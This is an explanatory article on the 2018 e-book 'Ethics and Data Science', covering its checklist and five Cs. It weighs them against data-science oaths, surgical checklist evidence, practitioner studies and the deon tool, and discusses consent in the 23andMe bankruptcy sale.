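# "Ethics and Data Science" (2018) by Mike Loukides, Hilary Mason and DJ Patil

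## The book, its authors and its reception

*Ethics and Data Science* (2018), by Mike Loukides, Hilary Mason and DJ Patil, is a 39-page e-book about how people who build data products can act on ethical principles in their daily work. A data product is a product or service that works by collecting and using data, such as a recommender, a credit score or a fitness map. O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical books and courses, released the book for free. The first edition is dated 25 July 2018.

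The book has five chapters. "Doing Good Data Science" sets out the problem, and "Of Oaths and Checklists" gives thirteen questions for a team to work through at the start of a project and before each release. "The Five Cs" covers five guidelines for data products: consent, clarity, consistency, control and consequences. "Data's Day of Reckoning" deals with the teams and companies where data scientists work, and "Case Studies" refers readers to a set of fictional cases from Princeton University. The same material ran as essays on O'Reilly Radar, the publisher's blog. The checklist essay came out on 17 July, about a week before the book, and the case studies essay came out on 7 August.

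Loukides, a vice president at O'Reilly, had edited Mason's and Patil's earlier books. Mason is a data scientist with a background in machine learning. She and Patil had already written *Data Driven*, about how companies build a "data culture". Patil traces the new book to *Data Driven* in his announcement, *Ethics + Data Science*. He writes that after publishing the earlier book, he and Mason realized how little anyone was doing for technologists who wanted to do the right thing.

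Patil is the best known of the three. He ran data teams at LinkedIn, where he helped coin the job title "data scientist", and was the first US chief data scientist from 2015 to 2017, under President Obama. According to Kampfe's April 2019 interview, *On Data Ethics*, his work there led to nearly 40 chief data officer posts across the federal government and to programmes on precision medicine, policing data and criminal justice. Yarowsky (2025), in *Civic Technology and the Institutionalization of Human-Centered Data*, reports that during those years Patil visited a jail for a justice project and asked the inmates what they wished the President knew. Their answers showed him how little his datasets captured of the lives they were supposed to describe. He made much the same point to Kampfe, that "the edge cases have names", about product teams who dismiss people as edge cases.

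### From a code of ethics to doubts about oaths

The book appeared during a busy few months for data ethics, after two other books had raised related concerns. Cathy O'Neil, a former Wall Street analyst, published *Weapons of Math Destruction* in 2016. The publisher's description, reprinted in Global Nerdy's *Data science reading list for Wednesday, October 31, 2018* (2018), gives the typical case of a poor student whom a lending model turns down because of a zip code, and who loses an education that might have led out of poverty. O'Neil had also proposed an oath for data scientists, modelled on the Hippocratic Oath of doctors. In an interview with Upchurch, *To work for society, data scientists need a hippocratic oath with teeth*, she complained of "a total disconnect" between the people who build algorithms and the people who live with the results. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*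 followed in January 2018, with testimony from families who dealt with public services through automated systems.

Around the start of February 2018, Patil called on data scientists to write a code of ethics. He wanted it to do for them what "do no harm" does for medicine, and he insisted that the whole community write it. Microsoft had also suggested in January that a pledge for coders "could make sense", and a National Academies report that year discussed oaths for data science but called them "necessary but not sufficient".

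On 6 February Patil opened the Data For Good Exchange, a meeting in San Francisco where dozens of data scientists from companies, governments and nonprofits began the drafting. WIRED's *Should Data Scientists Adhere to a Hippocratic Oath?* reported that participants produced 20 principles that day, including "Bias will exist. Measure it. Plan for it," and that the organizers hoped for 100,000 signatures. Patil called the event the field's "Constitutional Convention".

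The pledge drew objections at once, some from participants, who debated whether a voluntary code would protect anyone who raised a concern at work and whether raising one would achieve much. Rishiraj Pravahan, a data scientist at AT&T, supported the pledge but told WIRED about a refusal that had not stopped a project. He and a colleague had declined to work on it because they thought the company involved was unethical, and their employer respected their decision but assigned other people to the job. Schaun Wheeler, a data scientist at a marketing company, had already argued in HackerNoon's *On the difficulty of creating a data science code of ethics* that codes are "just words" without a way to punish those who ignore them.

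Eubanks (2018), in *A Hippocratic Oath for Data Science*, worried instead about who was missing from the drafting of the principles, which came mainly from industry and academia. She accepted that practitioners should lead the writing of their own code of ethics, but thought they could learn from the people subject to the most punitive systems. She published her own oath, which includes a promise that informed consent will always prevail over convenience of design.

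In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used data from millions of Facebook profiles for political targeting. Patil had already called for a code of ethics by then, but the scandal helps explain why readers were receptive to a short, free book on data ethics that summer.

Five months after Patil launched a campaign for something very like an oath, he, Loukides and Mason wrote of oaths in O'Reilly's *Of Oaths and Checklists* that "we are skeptical about their value". The next section covers their reasons. The break was less sharp than the essay's tone suggests, though. They credited the year's discussion with making developers aware that their work is not neutral, and they noted that their checklist covers most of what they had seen in the various data oaths. So the February drafting fed into the checklist.

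Patil continued to support codes of ethics. In April 2019 he told Kampfe that codes and oaths are "great" but not very effective at policing an organization, and he used the National Academies' formula: necessary, but not sufficient. That September, Noyes (2019) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Code of Ethics Can Guide Responsible Data Use* that Patil said the field needs a code of ethics akin to the Hippocratic Oath. His remarks there suggest a stock talk more than a return to his position of February 2018, since they repeat phrases from his announcement of the book almost word for word, including a warning that we "must expect to see the harm from data" increase. In *Is there a data science code of ethics?*, from an undated video course, Patil also speaks of an ethics that "goes beyond an oath" and lists the checklist, an ethics question in job interviews and a protected route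 for dissent. His settled view seems to be that a profession should have a code, but that a code alone will do little.

### The thesis

In *Doing Good Data Science*, Loukides, Mason and Patil (2018) begin by claiming that good standards already exist. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, has had a code of ethics since 1993, which they call clear, concise and "surprisingly forward-thinking", and the American Statistical Association has guidelines for working with data. They also claim that most data scientists and developers want to be fair and do not want to hurt their users, the exceptions being "criminals and con artists". If the principles are sound and the practitioners well-meaning, then problems must arise when someone has to turn a principle into a working system. They concede that fairness is hard to define, perhaps impossible,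 but deny that anyone must settle the definition before starting work.

"Ethics and Data Science" uses informed consent as its main example. Informed consent is agreement given by someone who understands what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse. Every code of data ethics requires it, but none explains how to get it. A passage from the Radar version, reprinted by the online digest The Living Library, compares three settings. A psychologist who interviews a few dozen people in person can explain the study and ask for consent. Getting consent is harder for an online shop, where a customer clicks on an item and then sees advertisements for it across the web. The shop could show a pop-up asking permission to use the click for advertising, but it might lose customers by asking. Consent is harder still for a social site, which may collect a profile today for experiments that nobody has designed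 yet. The site could show a form that says, in dense legal language, "we will use your data, but we don't know for what", or it could put an opt-out where no one will look. Either way, it would have a record of consent from people who didn't understand what they had agreed to.

The authors conclude from this that practitioners need "space to be ethical", meaning the chance to discuss what ethics requires in a given product, what it will cost and which solution to build. They observe that technologists share methods all the time at conferences and in open-source code, but rarely discuss how to obtain consent. The space must also exist inside companies, which cannot keep rushing products out and leaving the consequences for later. They compare this to computer security, where firms that skipped the precautions are now losing money and reputation.

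The online shop example's question about lost customers reveals a tension in this argument. A team might know exactly how to ask for consent and still not do so, because asking would reduce sales. Patil is franker about this in his announcement than in the chapter. He writes that people with the right instincts are often "sidelined due to business pressures", while others do not know what to ask. A list of questions is a plausible remedy for not knowing what to ask, but someone who has asked the right question and been overruled needs some power inside the company, which is why so much of the book's later advice concerns organizations.

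### The Princeton cases

The book's last chapter draws on work by Ed Felten, a computer scientist who then directed Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. His centre and the university's Center for Human Values, led by the political theorist Melissa Lane, had held workshops for engineers, philosophers and lawyers since 2017. The two centres released their first case studies in May 2018 (Sharlach, 2019, *Princeton collaboration brings new insights to the ethics of artificial intelligence*). Princeton University's *Case Study PDFs* lists six: a diabetes app, a sound-recognition app, a school that mines data on its pupils, a police chatbot, automated hiring and data analysis in the public sector.

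Each case is five to ten pages long, and Princeton University's *Case Study Methodology* recommends the cases for groups that can read in advance. Discussion questions interrupt the story so that readers must take a position before they learn what happened next. The viewpoint moves among the people involved to discourage readers from looking for a villain.

Princeton University's *Dynamic Sound Identification* (2018) is a good example. A small company builds Epimetheus, an app that recognizes music, birdsong and human voices and displays information about them. A much larger firm wants to buy it and asks for proof that the developers have minimized the risk of unexpected harm. One of the testers, Sybel, is a transgender woman. The app identifies her voice as male and links to videos of her from before her transition. The developers retrain it on more voices, including a varied set from transgender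 speakers, but this barely reduces the errors.

Outside reviewers then raise the problem of scale: the app's error rate of about 0.016% would mean 1,600 mistakes a day at ten million daily identifications. (Sharlach gives its accuracy as 99.84%, which would make the error rate ten times as large.) Some reviewers hold that the only acceptable rate is zero when errors affect people who are already marginalized. The company cannot reach zero, so it removes the gender label. Critics call this erasure and say it does not address the harm of labelling people at all. The developers reply that a young technology needs room to experiment, and the case ends without resolving the dispute.

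One of the checklist's thirteen questions is whether a team has tested for disparate error rates, which means a model is wrong more often for one group of people than for another. The Epimetheus team did test, found the disparity and could honestly tick the box. But answering the question did not settle whether to drop the label, delay the sale or abandon the feature. The cases give a team practice in arguing about such choices.

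### Reception, updates and later remarks

Few people seem to have reviewed the book. The nearest thing to a review is Willerton's (2020) column for technical communicators, *Ethical Use of Data Protects Technology Users and Producers*, which mostly summarises the book with approval. Willerton recommends it to anyone who handles other people's data, but cautions that checking a box does not ensure ethical behaviour.

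The book's influence is easier to see in tools and teaching. The makers of deon, a program that adds an ethics checklist to a data project, described their list as "heavily inspired" by the checklist essay. Boing Boing's *Customizable ethics checklists for Big Data researchers* (2018) quoted that passage three months after the book appeared. Data Advocacy for All, a teaching toolkit, includes Patil, Mason and Loukides's *Of Oaths and Checklists* (2018) as a reading on acting ethically with data. The Princeton cases are also taught on their own. In CS152's *Ethics and AI Assignment*, groups of two to four computing students choose one of the six cases and write about it. These are signs of use, but they don't show whether the users went on to build better products.

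Patil called the book a "0.1 release", to be improved like open-source software, and invited others to contribute, but little came of it. The GitHub repository, O'Reilly's *ethics-datascience* (2018), dates from 16 July 2018 and last changed in August 2019. By early 2025 it had 20 stars, two open issues and no forks (copies that other people make to develop further). It holds only a note sending visitors to another O'Reilly server. One reader copied the book's files in 2021, but by March 2024 had changed only links. The publisher's catalogue still lists the 39-page version of July 2018. The deon checklist, which its makers encourage teams to edit, came closer to what Patil had in mind.

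The book's licence is unclear. Patil promised that it would always be free and under a Creative Commons licence, so that others could fold it into their own work. He did not specify which Creative Commons licence, and they differ on commercial use and adaptation. The reader's copy of *Ethics and Data Science* carries the notice "All rights reserved" in O'Reilly's name, and O'Reilly's catalogue page now offers full access through paid membership. The checklist essay remains free to read on Radar. Anyone who wants to republish the book should ask O'Reilly first. The licence for the Princeton cases is clear, since every copy states that it is Creative Commons Attribution.

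Patil's later remarks complicate the book's faith in practitioners. He ended his 2018 announcement with "No one is coming, it's up to us." In 2023 he and seven co-authors wrote in *Ethical Responsibilities for Companies That Process Personal Data* (McCoy, Allen and colleagues, 2023) that "history has shown that self-regulation alone cannot curb unethical data practices". They repeat the 2018 complaint that published guidelines rarely spell out what their principles mean in practice, and they offer companies practical imperatives to adopt voluntarily. But they treat voluntary adoption as a stopgap and want laws to follow. Patil had already told WIRED in February 2018 that he hoped the draft code would shape policy.

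In November 2025 he spoke to students at Georgetown University. The Hoya's *AI Data Expert Praises DEI, Warns Against Data Misuse* reports that he thought legislation had been largely ineffective against the misuse of data. He advised students to join the companies and "try to make change from within", and called for whistleblower protection and diverse teams whose members can point out one another's blind spots. These views are close to the book's 2018 proposals. They also have more in common with the 2023 paper than it might seem, since McCoy and colleagues also find existing American law too weak. Neither The Hoya nor Yarowsky, who also wrote about the event, reports him saying whether the checklist or the five Cs had changed what companies do.

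## Why the authors prefer checklists to oaths

An oath is a personal pledge to ethical principles, usually made once. A code of ethics is a profession's written principles of conduct. The ACM's code is deliberately loose. An article in Communications of the ACM describes it as aspirational guidance for varied situations, not "a rigid set of rules to follow unthinkingly". A checklist is a list of items people work through every time they do a job.

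Loukides, Mason and Patil make four objections to oaths in the O'Reilly essay. First, people take an oath once and then have no reason to keep it in mind. Second, its principles are too general to act on. For centuries, doctors who meant to do no harm failed to wash their hands, and patients died without the doctors knowing why. Third, people who have endorsed an oath may assume that whatever they do is ethical. Fourth, a promise to obtain informed consent includes no method for obtaining it from millions of users. The last three objections also apply to codes of ethics, but the first applies mainly to oaths, since a developer can reread the ACM code at any time.

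The charge of vagueness fits some oaths better than others. Eubanks had published her "Oath of Digital Non-Harm" five months before the essay. Some of its promises, such as respecting people's integrity and wisdom, are as broad as the authors complain. But whoever takes it also promises not to collect data for its own sake, not to keep data merely because they can, and not to design a system that overturns an established legal right of the poor. A developer working on a benefits system could check the design against the law to see whether it broke that last promise. None of the thirteen questions on the authors' checklist is about whether to collect the data at all. Eubanks's rule that consent comes before convenience also settles one conflict in advance, which is hard to do with a list of "have we done this?" questions.

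Her oath still depends on the person who takes it. In his Hacker Noon essay, written before the checklist, Wheeler argues that this is a problem in data science because a code works only if a cohesive community enforces it and the profession has a simple core purpose, as medicine has in saving life. He thinks data science has neither. He also argues that the scandals behind the calls for a code were cases of poor design, and so failures of competence rather than morals. If he is right, a checklist is the better tool, because it can catch the mistakes of people who mean well. But his point about enforcement applies to the checklist too, since the authors propose no penalty for a team that skips it.

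Mannell, Fordyce and Jethani (2023), in *Oaths and the ethics of automated data*, object to an oath on broader grounds, calling it an individual solution to a systemic problem. Doctors have a clear professional identity, so their profession can discipline them, but many kinds of people handle data and it is unclear who would punish a breach. Harm is also harder to define than in medicine. An oath would therefore mostly penalize workers, while the companies that profit from the data would escape responsibility. A checklist answers part of this by giving the task to a team instead of an individual, but the team is still made up of employees. Mannell and colleagues do see some value in proposals for oaths as a way to encourage cultural change. Loukides, Mason and Patil similarly see an oath's value in the process of writing it.

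### An experiment with the ACM code

Four months after the essay came out, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) reported a direct test of a code in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a questionnaire in which each had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios, many based on dilemmas developers had posted online, by choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

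The code made no significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any scenario. In one scenario, a developer could either copy data to a personal drive to continue working at home or stay late at the office. Staying late was the choice of 84% of professionals, both among those who saw the code (41 of 49) and among those who did not (47 of 56).

This gives limited support to the authors' doubts about written principles. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general reminder rather than with no mention of ethics. It measured what people said they would do, and a larger sample might have revealed a small effect. Earlier research from other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two that found no effect. *On the Efficiency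 of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several more to support the view that guidelines alone do not change decisions. The experiment also didn't include a checklist, so it can't show that one would have worked better.

One scenario in the study by McNamara and colleagues resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. None of the 19 students who recognized the story said they would write such software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow that kind of news may differ from the rest in other ways, but the researchers suggest that well-known cases might influence developers where a code of ethics does not.

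### The thirteen questions

The authors want a team to see the checklist early, so that nobody meets new requirements at the last minute. Grouped by subject, the questions are:

| Subject | What the team asks itself |
|---|---|
| Misuse and security | Have we listed the ways someone could attack or abuse the technology? Do we have a plan to protect user data? |
| Fairness | Have we tested whether the training data is fair and representative? Have we studied possible sources of bias in it? Have we tested for fairness across user groups? Have we tested for disparate error rates across those groups? Do we monitor the model for drift, so that it stays fair over time? |
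| The team | Do we have a diversity of opinions, backgrounds and kinds of thought? |
| Consent | What kind of consent do we need? Do we have a way to gather it? Have we explained clearly what users are agreeing to? |
| When things go wrong | Can people get redress if the results harm them? Can we shut the software down if it behaves badly? |

The authors defend the checklist's short form by arguing that "have we done this?" does not leave "much room to wiggle". For example, a team must say whether it has built a way to gather consent. The authors admit that the team may have built a bad one, but ticking the box at least puts the team on record as having built it.

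They contrast this with the UK government's Data Ethics Workbook, which accompanied a 2018 framework of seven principles. UKAuthority's *Seven principles come with workbook and consultation* describes the workbook as a place to record ethical decisions about a project. The authors object to its 46 open-ended questions. They concede that anyone who answered them all would have thought carefully, but argue that asking developers to do so "is an effective way to ensure that ethical thought doesn't happen".

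The UK framework had a more basic problem than the length of its form. The UK government's *Updating the Government Data Ethics Framework* (2020) reports that officials surveyed government data practitioners before revising the framework and found little awareness that it existed. The revision cut the principles to three, added five actions and introduced scores. In the revised *Data Ethics Framework* (2020), teams rate a project's fairness from 0, for a significant risk of harm or discrimination, to 5, for just and equitable outcomes.

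The latest version is longer again. It has seven principles and a new self-assessment tool, which draw on feedback from more than 100 users, according to the UK government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025). The government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025) also deals with clashes between principles. For instance, collecting more demographic data can expose bias but reduce privacy. The framework recommends consulting the affected communities and human rights law. The authors' checklist gives no advice on such clashes.

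Several of their questions also fail their own test of simplicity. "What kind of user consent do we need?" has no yes-or-no answer. A team can always study sources of bias further, and it can hardly change its own membership the week before a release. "Fair" appears in three of the questions without a definition. The third objection to oaths also applies to checklists, because a team with thirteen ticked boxes may feel as safe as one that has sworn an oath. A tick does have one advantage over an oath, because it records a specific claim that someone can check later.

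### When two fairness tests disagree

The question about disparate error rates seems to be one of the most precise on the list. Suppose a lender wants to check a loan-approval model on two groups of 100 applicants each, and 50 people in group A would repay a loan but only 20 in group B would.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay, and approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would default | 50 | 80 |
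| Would default, and approved | 10 | 16 |
| All approved | 50 | 32 |
| Share of approved who repay | 80% | 50% |

In each group, the model wrongly refuses 20% of the people who would repay (10 of 50, and 4 of 20) and wrongly approves 20% of those who would default (10 of 50, and 16 of 80). The error rates match, so the team can honestly tick that item on the checklist.

The neighbouring question, about fairness across user groups, could reasonably mean that approved applicants should be equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to. The model fails that test. An approved applicant has an 80% chance of repaying in group A but only 50% in group B, so half of group B's borrowers will default.

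The lender could apply a stricter standard to group B and approve only 15 people, of whom 12 would repay. Approved applicants in both groups would then have an 80% chance of repaying. But the lender would refuse 8 of the 20 people in group B who would have repaid, or 40%, compared with 20% in group A.

Better engineering might not remove the conflict. The odds of repayment among approved applicants equal the odds in the whole group times the approval rate of applicants who would repay, divided by the approval rate of those who would default. When error rates are equal, both groups' odds are multiplied by the same number, here 80% divided by 20%, or 4. The odds therefore rise from 1:1 to 4:1 in Group A and from 1:4 to 1:1 in Group B. As long as the groups repay at different rates and the model approves some people who default, the team has to choose between the two tests. The checklist can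 remind the team to run both, but it doesn't help them choose.

### The surgical evidence

The authors took their model from Atul Gawande, a surgeon whose 2009 book *The Checklist Manifesto* describes how capable people under stress forget simple steps. They overstate the evidence when they write that checklists "eliminated almost completely" mistakes such as operating on the wrong leg or leaving a sponge inside a patient.

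The best-known study is *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009). Eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, adopted a 19-item list from the World Health Organization. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. Those are large improvements, but most of the complications remained, and the study had no comparison group of hospitals that didn't adopt the list.

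Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied the adoption of checklists across a whole province. They compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 100,000 procedures in each period. After adjustment, the risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The result for deaths is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise, so a modest benefit is possible, but not one close to the halving in the eight-hospital study.

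Urbach, Dimick, Haynes and Gawande's *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019) presents both sides of the debate. Urbach and Dimick pointed out that surgical deaths were already falling, which makes checklists look more effective in any before-and-after comparison. They also said that the striking results came from hospitals or patients where staff had completed the checklist, and such teams probably differ in other ways. The one published randomized trial, at two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. Urbach and Dimick still wanted hospitals to keep using checklists because they improve teamwork and engage nurses.

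Haynes and Gawande replied that Ontario's hospitals had had the checklist for only three months, and that the figures included many low-risk outpatient procedures. In Scotland, where a national programme helped hospitals use the checklist, surgical deaths fell by 39%, with no such change among patients who did not have operations. England made the checklist compulsory early on without that support, and hospitals completed the paperwork very well but used the checklist inconsistently. Haynes and Gawande accepted that the teams most able to improve may also be the ones that use a checklist well.

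*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024), a recent review, found evidence for the checklist. Complications fell in nine of the ten studies that reported them, and deaths fell in 12 of 13. But none of the 13 was randomized, and the count shows only the direction of each change. The 12 must include Ontario's statistically insignificant fall in deaths, since the only exception was a Swiss hospital where deaths rose.

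Surgeons still occasionally operate on the wrong leg or leave a sponge in a patient. Bettis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events*, note that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received 119 reports of objects left in patients and 127 of wrong surgery in 2024. *Rates of Serious Surgical Errors in California and Plans to Prevent Recurrence* counted 142 serious errors over a decade, about one in 200,000 operations. After such errors, state regulators almost always recommended that someone monitor whether staff followed the checklist.

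The surgical evidence seems to support a checklist accompanied by training and backing from management. A free list on a publisher's website is closer to what happened in England. Data work also differs from surgery, where everyone agrees that the surgeon should cut the correct leg. The lender's team in the example above could complete every item and still disagree about what counted as correct.

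### What practitioners wanted from a checklist

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) discuss this difference in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They reviewed existing AI ethics checklists, including the one by Loukides, Mason and Patil and the UK workbook, and found that few had involved practitioners in their design. Most of these checklists used yes-or-no questions, which in their view turn hard decisions into a "deceptively simple compliance process". They suggest structural engineering as a better model than surgery, because engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody can list in advance.

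The researchers then designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They interviewed 14 of them and ran workshops in which 38 people marked up a draft with notes and coloured dots to show which items would be easy or difficult. The finished list covers a product's development from first idea to later updates. Teams use it to "scrutinize" their plans and define their own fairness criteria, with no fixed threshold.

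The main problem for these practitioners, more than forgetting, was that work on fairness depended on individuals who cared about it. One described being "this annoying squeaky wheel" because no stage of the process called for anyone to raise a concern, and others worried about their careers. The practitioners hoped a checklist would make objections a normal part of the job, and some compared it to the "big red button" of software security. One product manager explained that when a team has too much to do, it first drops whatever is not an official process.

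They also said that the list had to fit the team's existing stages of work and that teams had to be able to adapt it. They wanted examples and guidance to go with it. Above all they wanted support from leadership, perhaps by making fairness one of the measures the company used to judge its managers. Several feared that teams would otherwise do the minimum and declare themselves finished. These are the views of volunteers, many recruited through one another, and Madaio and colleagues did not test whether the checklist made any product fairer. But these views are close to the findings on surgical checklists, which even sceptics credit with helping nurses take part.

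Adapting a checklist takes work. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, asked 13 practitioners from seven organizations to fit the 2020 checklist to their own projects while thinking aloud. Most assumed that a project manager would do the work, but few could say who should decide whether a team had completed an item properly, or who could stop a release if it had not. One participant liked a question about who would gain or lose power through a system, but predicted that colleagues would ask, "Well, what do I do about that?" Arguing over which items to keep could also help teams develop a shared vocabulary and get better at spotting possible harms.

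### deon

One of the 13 had used deon, a software tool that the authors' checklist inspired. DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* explains that a data scientist types a single command, and the program writes a checklist into the project's files, next to the code. The default list has 21 items in five stages: data collection, storage, analysis, modelling and deployment.

DrivenData's checklist keeps most of the original thirteen questions in some form. It combines the three on consent into one, which specifies that people must actively opt in and understand the uses of their data. It lists disparate error rates as an example of a fairness test instead of a separate item, and replaces the question about the team's diversity with one about consulting affected communities and subject experts. DrivenData also adds items on deleting data when it is no longer needed and on collecting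 less personal information, both close to promises in Eubanks's oath. Other new items cover variables that stand in for race or sex, the side effects of optimizing for a chosen metric, and whether the team can explain a decision to the person it affects.

The larger change is in how DrivenData expects people to use the list. It describes the items as prompts for discussion among people acting in good faith, and it encourages teams to delete whatever does not apply and record their decisions. It pairs each item with real cases, and anyone who proposes a new item must supply a published example of actual harm. Using real cases fits the Volkswagen result, although DrivenData gives no evidence that the cases change what teams do.

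The deon user in the 2024 study, who managed data scientists on health projects, went through the checklist with the team at a kickoff meeting and added items on medical privacy. When the question of whether the model included race or gender came up later, the team could refer back to that conversation. DrivenData also offers a badge that teams can display on a project's page to encourage others to adopt the tool, but a team can display it without having discussed any of the items.

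## Consent, clarity, consistency, control and consequences

The five Cs cover what a company owes the people whose data it uses. O'Reilly's *The five Cs* begins with the trust that internet companies, retailers and data brokers have lost, and proposes a "golden rule" as a first step towards regaining it: "treat others' data as you would have others treat your own data."

Loukides, Mason and Patil admit that the rule isn't enough. Few data scientists have thought about how someone could abuse their own data, and those who have must still work out how to apply this to their designs. People also face different risks. A developer who is happy to share a running route may not think of a user who is hiding from a violent partner. Patil told Kampfe that the imaginary users in product plans are cheerful people, never victims of domestic violence. "Ethics and Data Science" therefore calls for guidelines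 that force developers to talk to users and to anyone the data might harm.

Patil also explained that the guidelines began when he, Loukides and Mason asked which abuses involving data had led to lasting change. They settled on the crimes of the Nazis, which led to the Nuremberg Code and its requirement of consent in medical research. Then they imagined the same regime with modern databases, and concluded that consent was good but not enough.

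### What each C means

Consent is agreement about what data a service collects and how it will use that data. *Ethics and Data Science* objects that users can only accept or refuse the terms. Companies negotiating a contract exchange drafts, but a patient checking in to a hospital must sign a form that gives the hospital the right to use their data, usually with no way to allow some uses and refuse others.

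Clarity means that people understand what they have agreed to. Eventbrite's user agreement gave the company the right to send a video team to any event listed on its site, and exclusive copyright in the recordings. Organizers had consented to this, but few knew it until some readers noticed the clause. Eventbrite removed the clause after a backlash. People who took the Facebook quiz behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal knew they were answering questions, but may not have known that they were also handing over their friends' data.

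Consistency means that a company keeps to its agreements over time, which includes keeping data secure. Facebook first responded to the Cambridge Analytica scandal by denying a data breach. Loukides, Mason and Patil accept that no intruder had stolen anything, but they call it a breach of trust because Facebook had not consistently enforced its agreement and users could no longer predict what it would do.

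Control is what users can do with their data after handing it over. Someone who removes their political views from a Facebook profile can't tell whether Facebook deletes them or keeps using them to choose advertisements. A company that openly refused to ever delete data would be clear and consistent, but its users would have no control.

Consequences are the harms that data might do to a person or a group, regardless of what users agreed to. "Ethics and Data Science" gives the examples of AOL, which released search records to researchers in 2006, and Strava, a fitness app whose public map exposed military bases in 2018. It blames both companies for not thinking ahead, but doesn't conclude that either should have kept its data private, since that would ignore the good the data could do. Willerton interprets "consequences" more strictly, as sometimes requiring a company to give up a risky product.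 The stricter reading is more useful to a team, because discussing harm is unlikely to prevent much of it if the discussion can never stop a release.

### How harmless data becomes dangerous

The authors warn that data can be dangerous even if nobody publishes it, because combining two data sets can reveal more than either does alone. Their example is a thief who combines running routes with records from smart locks. They don't spell out the steps, but it could work like this:

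1. The running data contains no names. It shows that someone starts from the same street at 6:30 every Tuesday and returns 50 minutes later. The thief doesn't know which house the runner lives in, or whether anyone else is at home.
2. The lock data has no names either. It shows that one door on that street locks at 6:28 on Tuesdays and opens at 7:22. On its own, this could mean that someone has gone out for an hour or that one person left and another came back.
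3. The times and the place match, so the thief can link the runner to the door. If nobody else uses the lock during the run for several weeks, the house is probably empty.

Removing names would not have helped, because the thief matched the records by place and time. AOL had replaced its users' names with numbers, but *New York Times* reporters identified one of them, Thelma Arnold, from searches about her town and people who shared her surname.

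A patient's month of birth and the date of an operation can be enough for an outsider to find that patient's record in a medical database. Suppose the database covers 500,000 people born over 30 years, about 1,400 of them in any given month. If each had one operation in the past 20 years, the chance that it fell on a particular day is about 1 in 7,300. Usually, then, nobody else born in the same month as the patient had an operation on the same day, and only one record matches.

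### Consent and consistency in the sale of 23andMe

Loukides, Mason and Patil ask what happens to people's data "when one company buys another". In 2019 Patil asked Kampfe about a more specific case, in which a company goes bankrupt and a buyer wants only its data. The genetic-testing company 23andMe held DNA results and saliva samples from millions of customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025.

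The opinion of the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri in *In re 23andMe Holding Co* sets out what customers had agreed to. To open an account, they ticked a box stating that they had read the terms and the privacy statement, though they did not have to open either. Every version of the privacy statement since 2007 had included a warning that 23andMe might sell personal information as part of a sale of the business. Elsewhere on its website, the company repeatedly assured customers that they controlled their genetic data.

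TTAM, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up to make the purchase, paid $305 million. More than 30 states objected at first, and five still opposed the sale when Judge Brian Walsh ruled. A court-appointed privacy ombudsman, Neil Richards, recommended that 23andMe obtain separate, express consent from each customer before the transfer. Failing that, he proposed that the buyer could hold the data but not use it until customers agreed. His weakest option was to notify customers and remind them that they could delete their data.

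Walsh approved the sale without requiring new consent. 23andMe would move its assets into a new company and then sell that company to TTAM, so Walsh wrote that the deal "involves a sale of customer data only in a technical sense" (OPB, *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder*, 2025). California's lawyer disagreed, telling the court that the deal "has always been a sale of DNA to a third party" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

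There were good reasons to approve the sale. TTAM promised to keep the same staff and privacy policy, to let customers delete their data and to share nothing personal with insurers. Most of the creditors were customers whose data hackers had accessed in 2023, and they had few other prospects of compensation. But the case for the sale also depended on what counts as consent. It went ahead on the basis of a ticked box and an old clause, while Richards wanted customers to make a fresh decision. Loukides, Mason and Patil complain about hospital forms, which suggests that they would side with Richards, but they don't say when an old agreement stops being good enough.

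23andMe did worse on consistency. Until December 2022, its notice for Californians stated in bold type that "we do not sell your Personal Information". The company then removed the sentence. Walsh held that under bankruptcy law, the policy in force on the day 23andMe filed applied, even if customers had read a different one when they joined. He acknowledged a scholar's warning that such a rule is "an invitation for mischief", but thought other laws would limit the damage.

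About 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts after the bankruptcy began, roughly one in eight.

### Why clear explanations may not be enough

Even if customers had understood the sale clause from the start, they might not have been able to make a good decision about it. The American privacy law scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that people cannot manage their privacy through consent even when they are well informed and rational.

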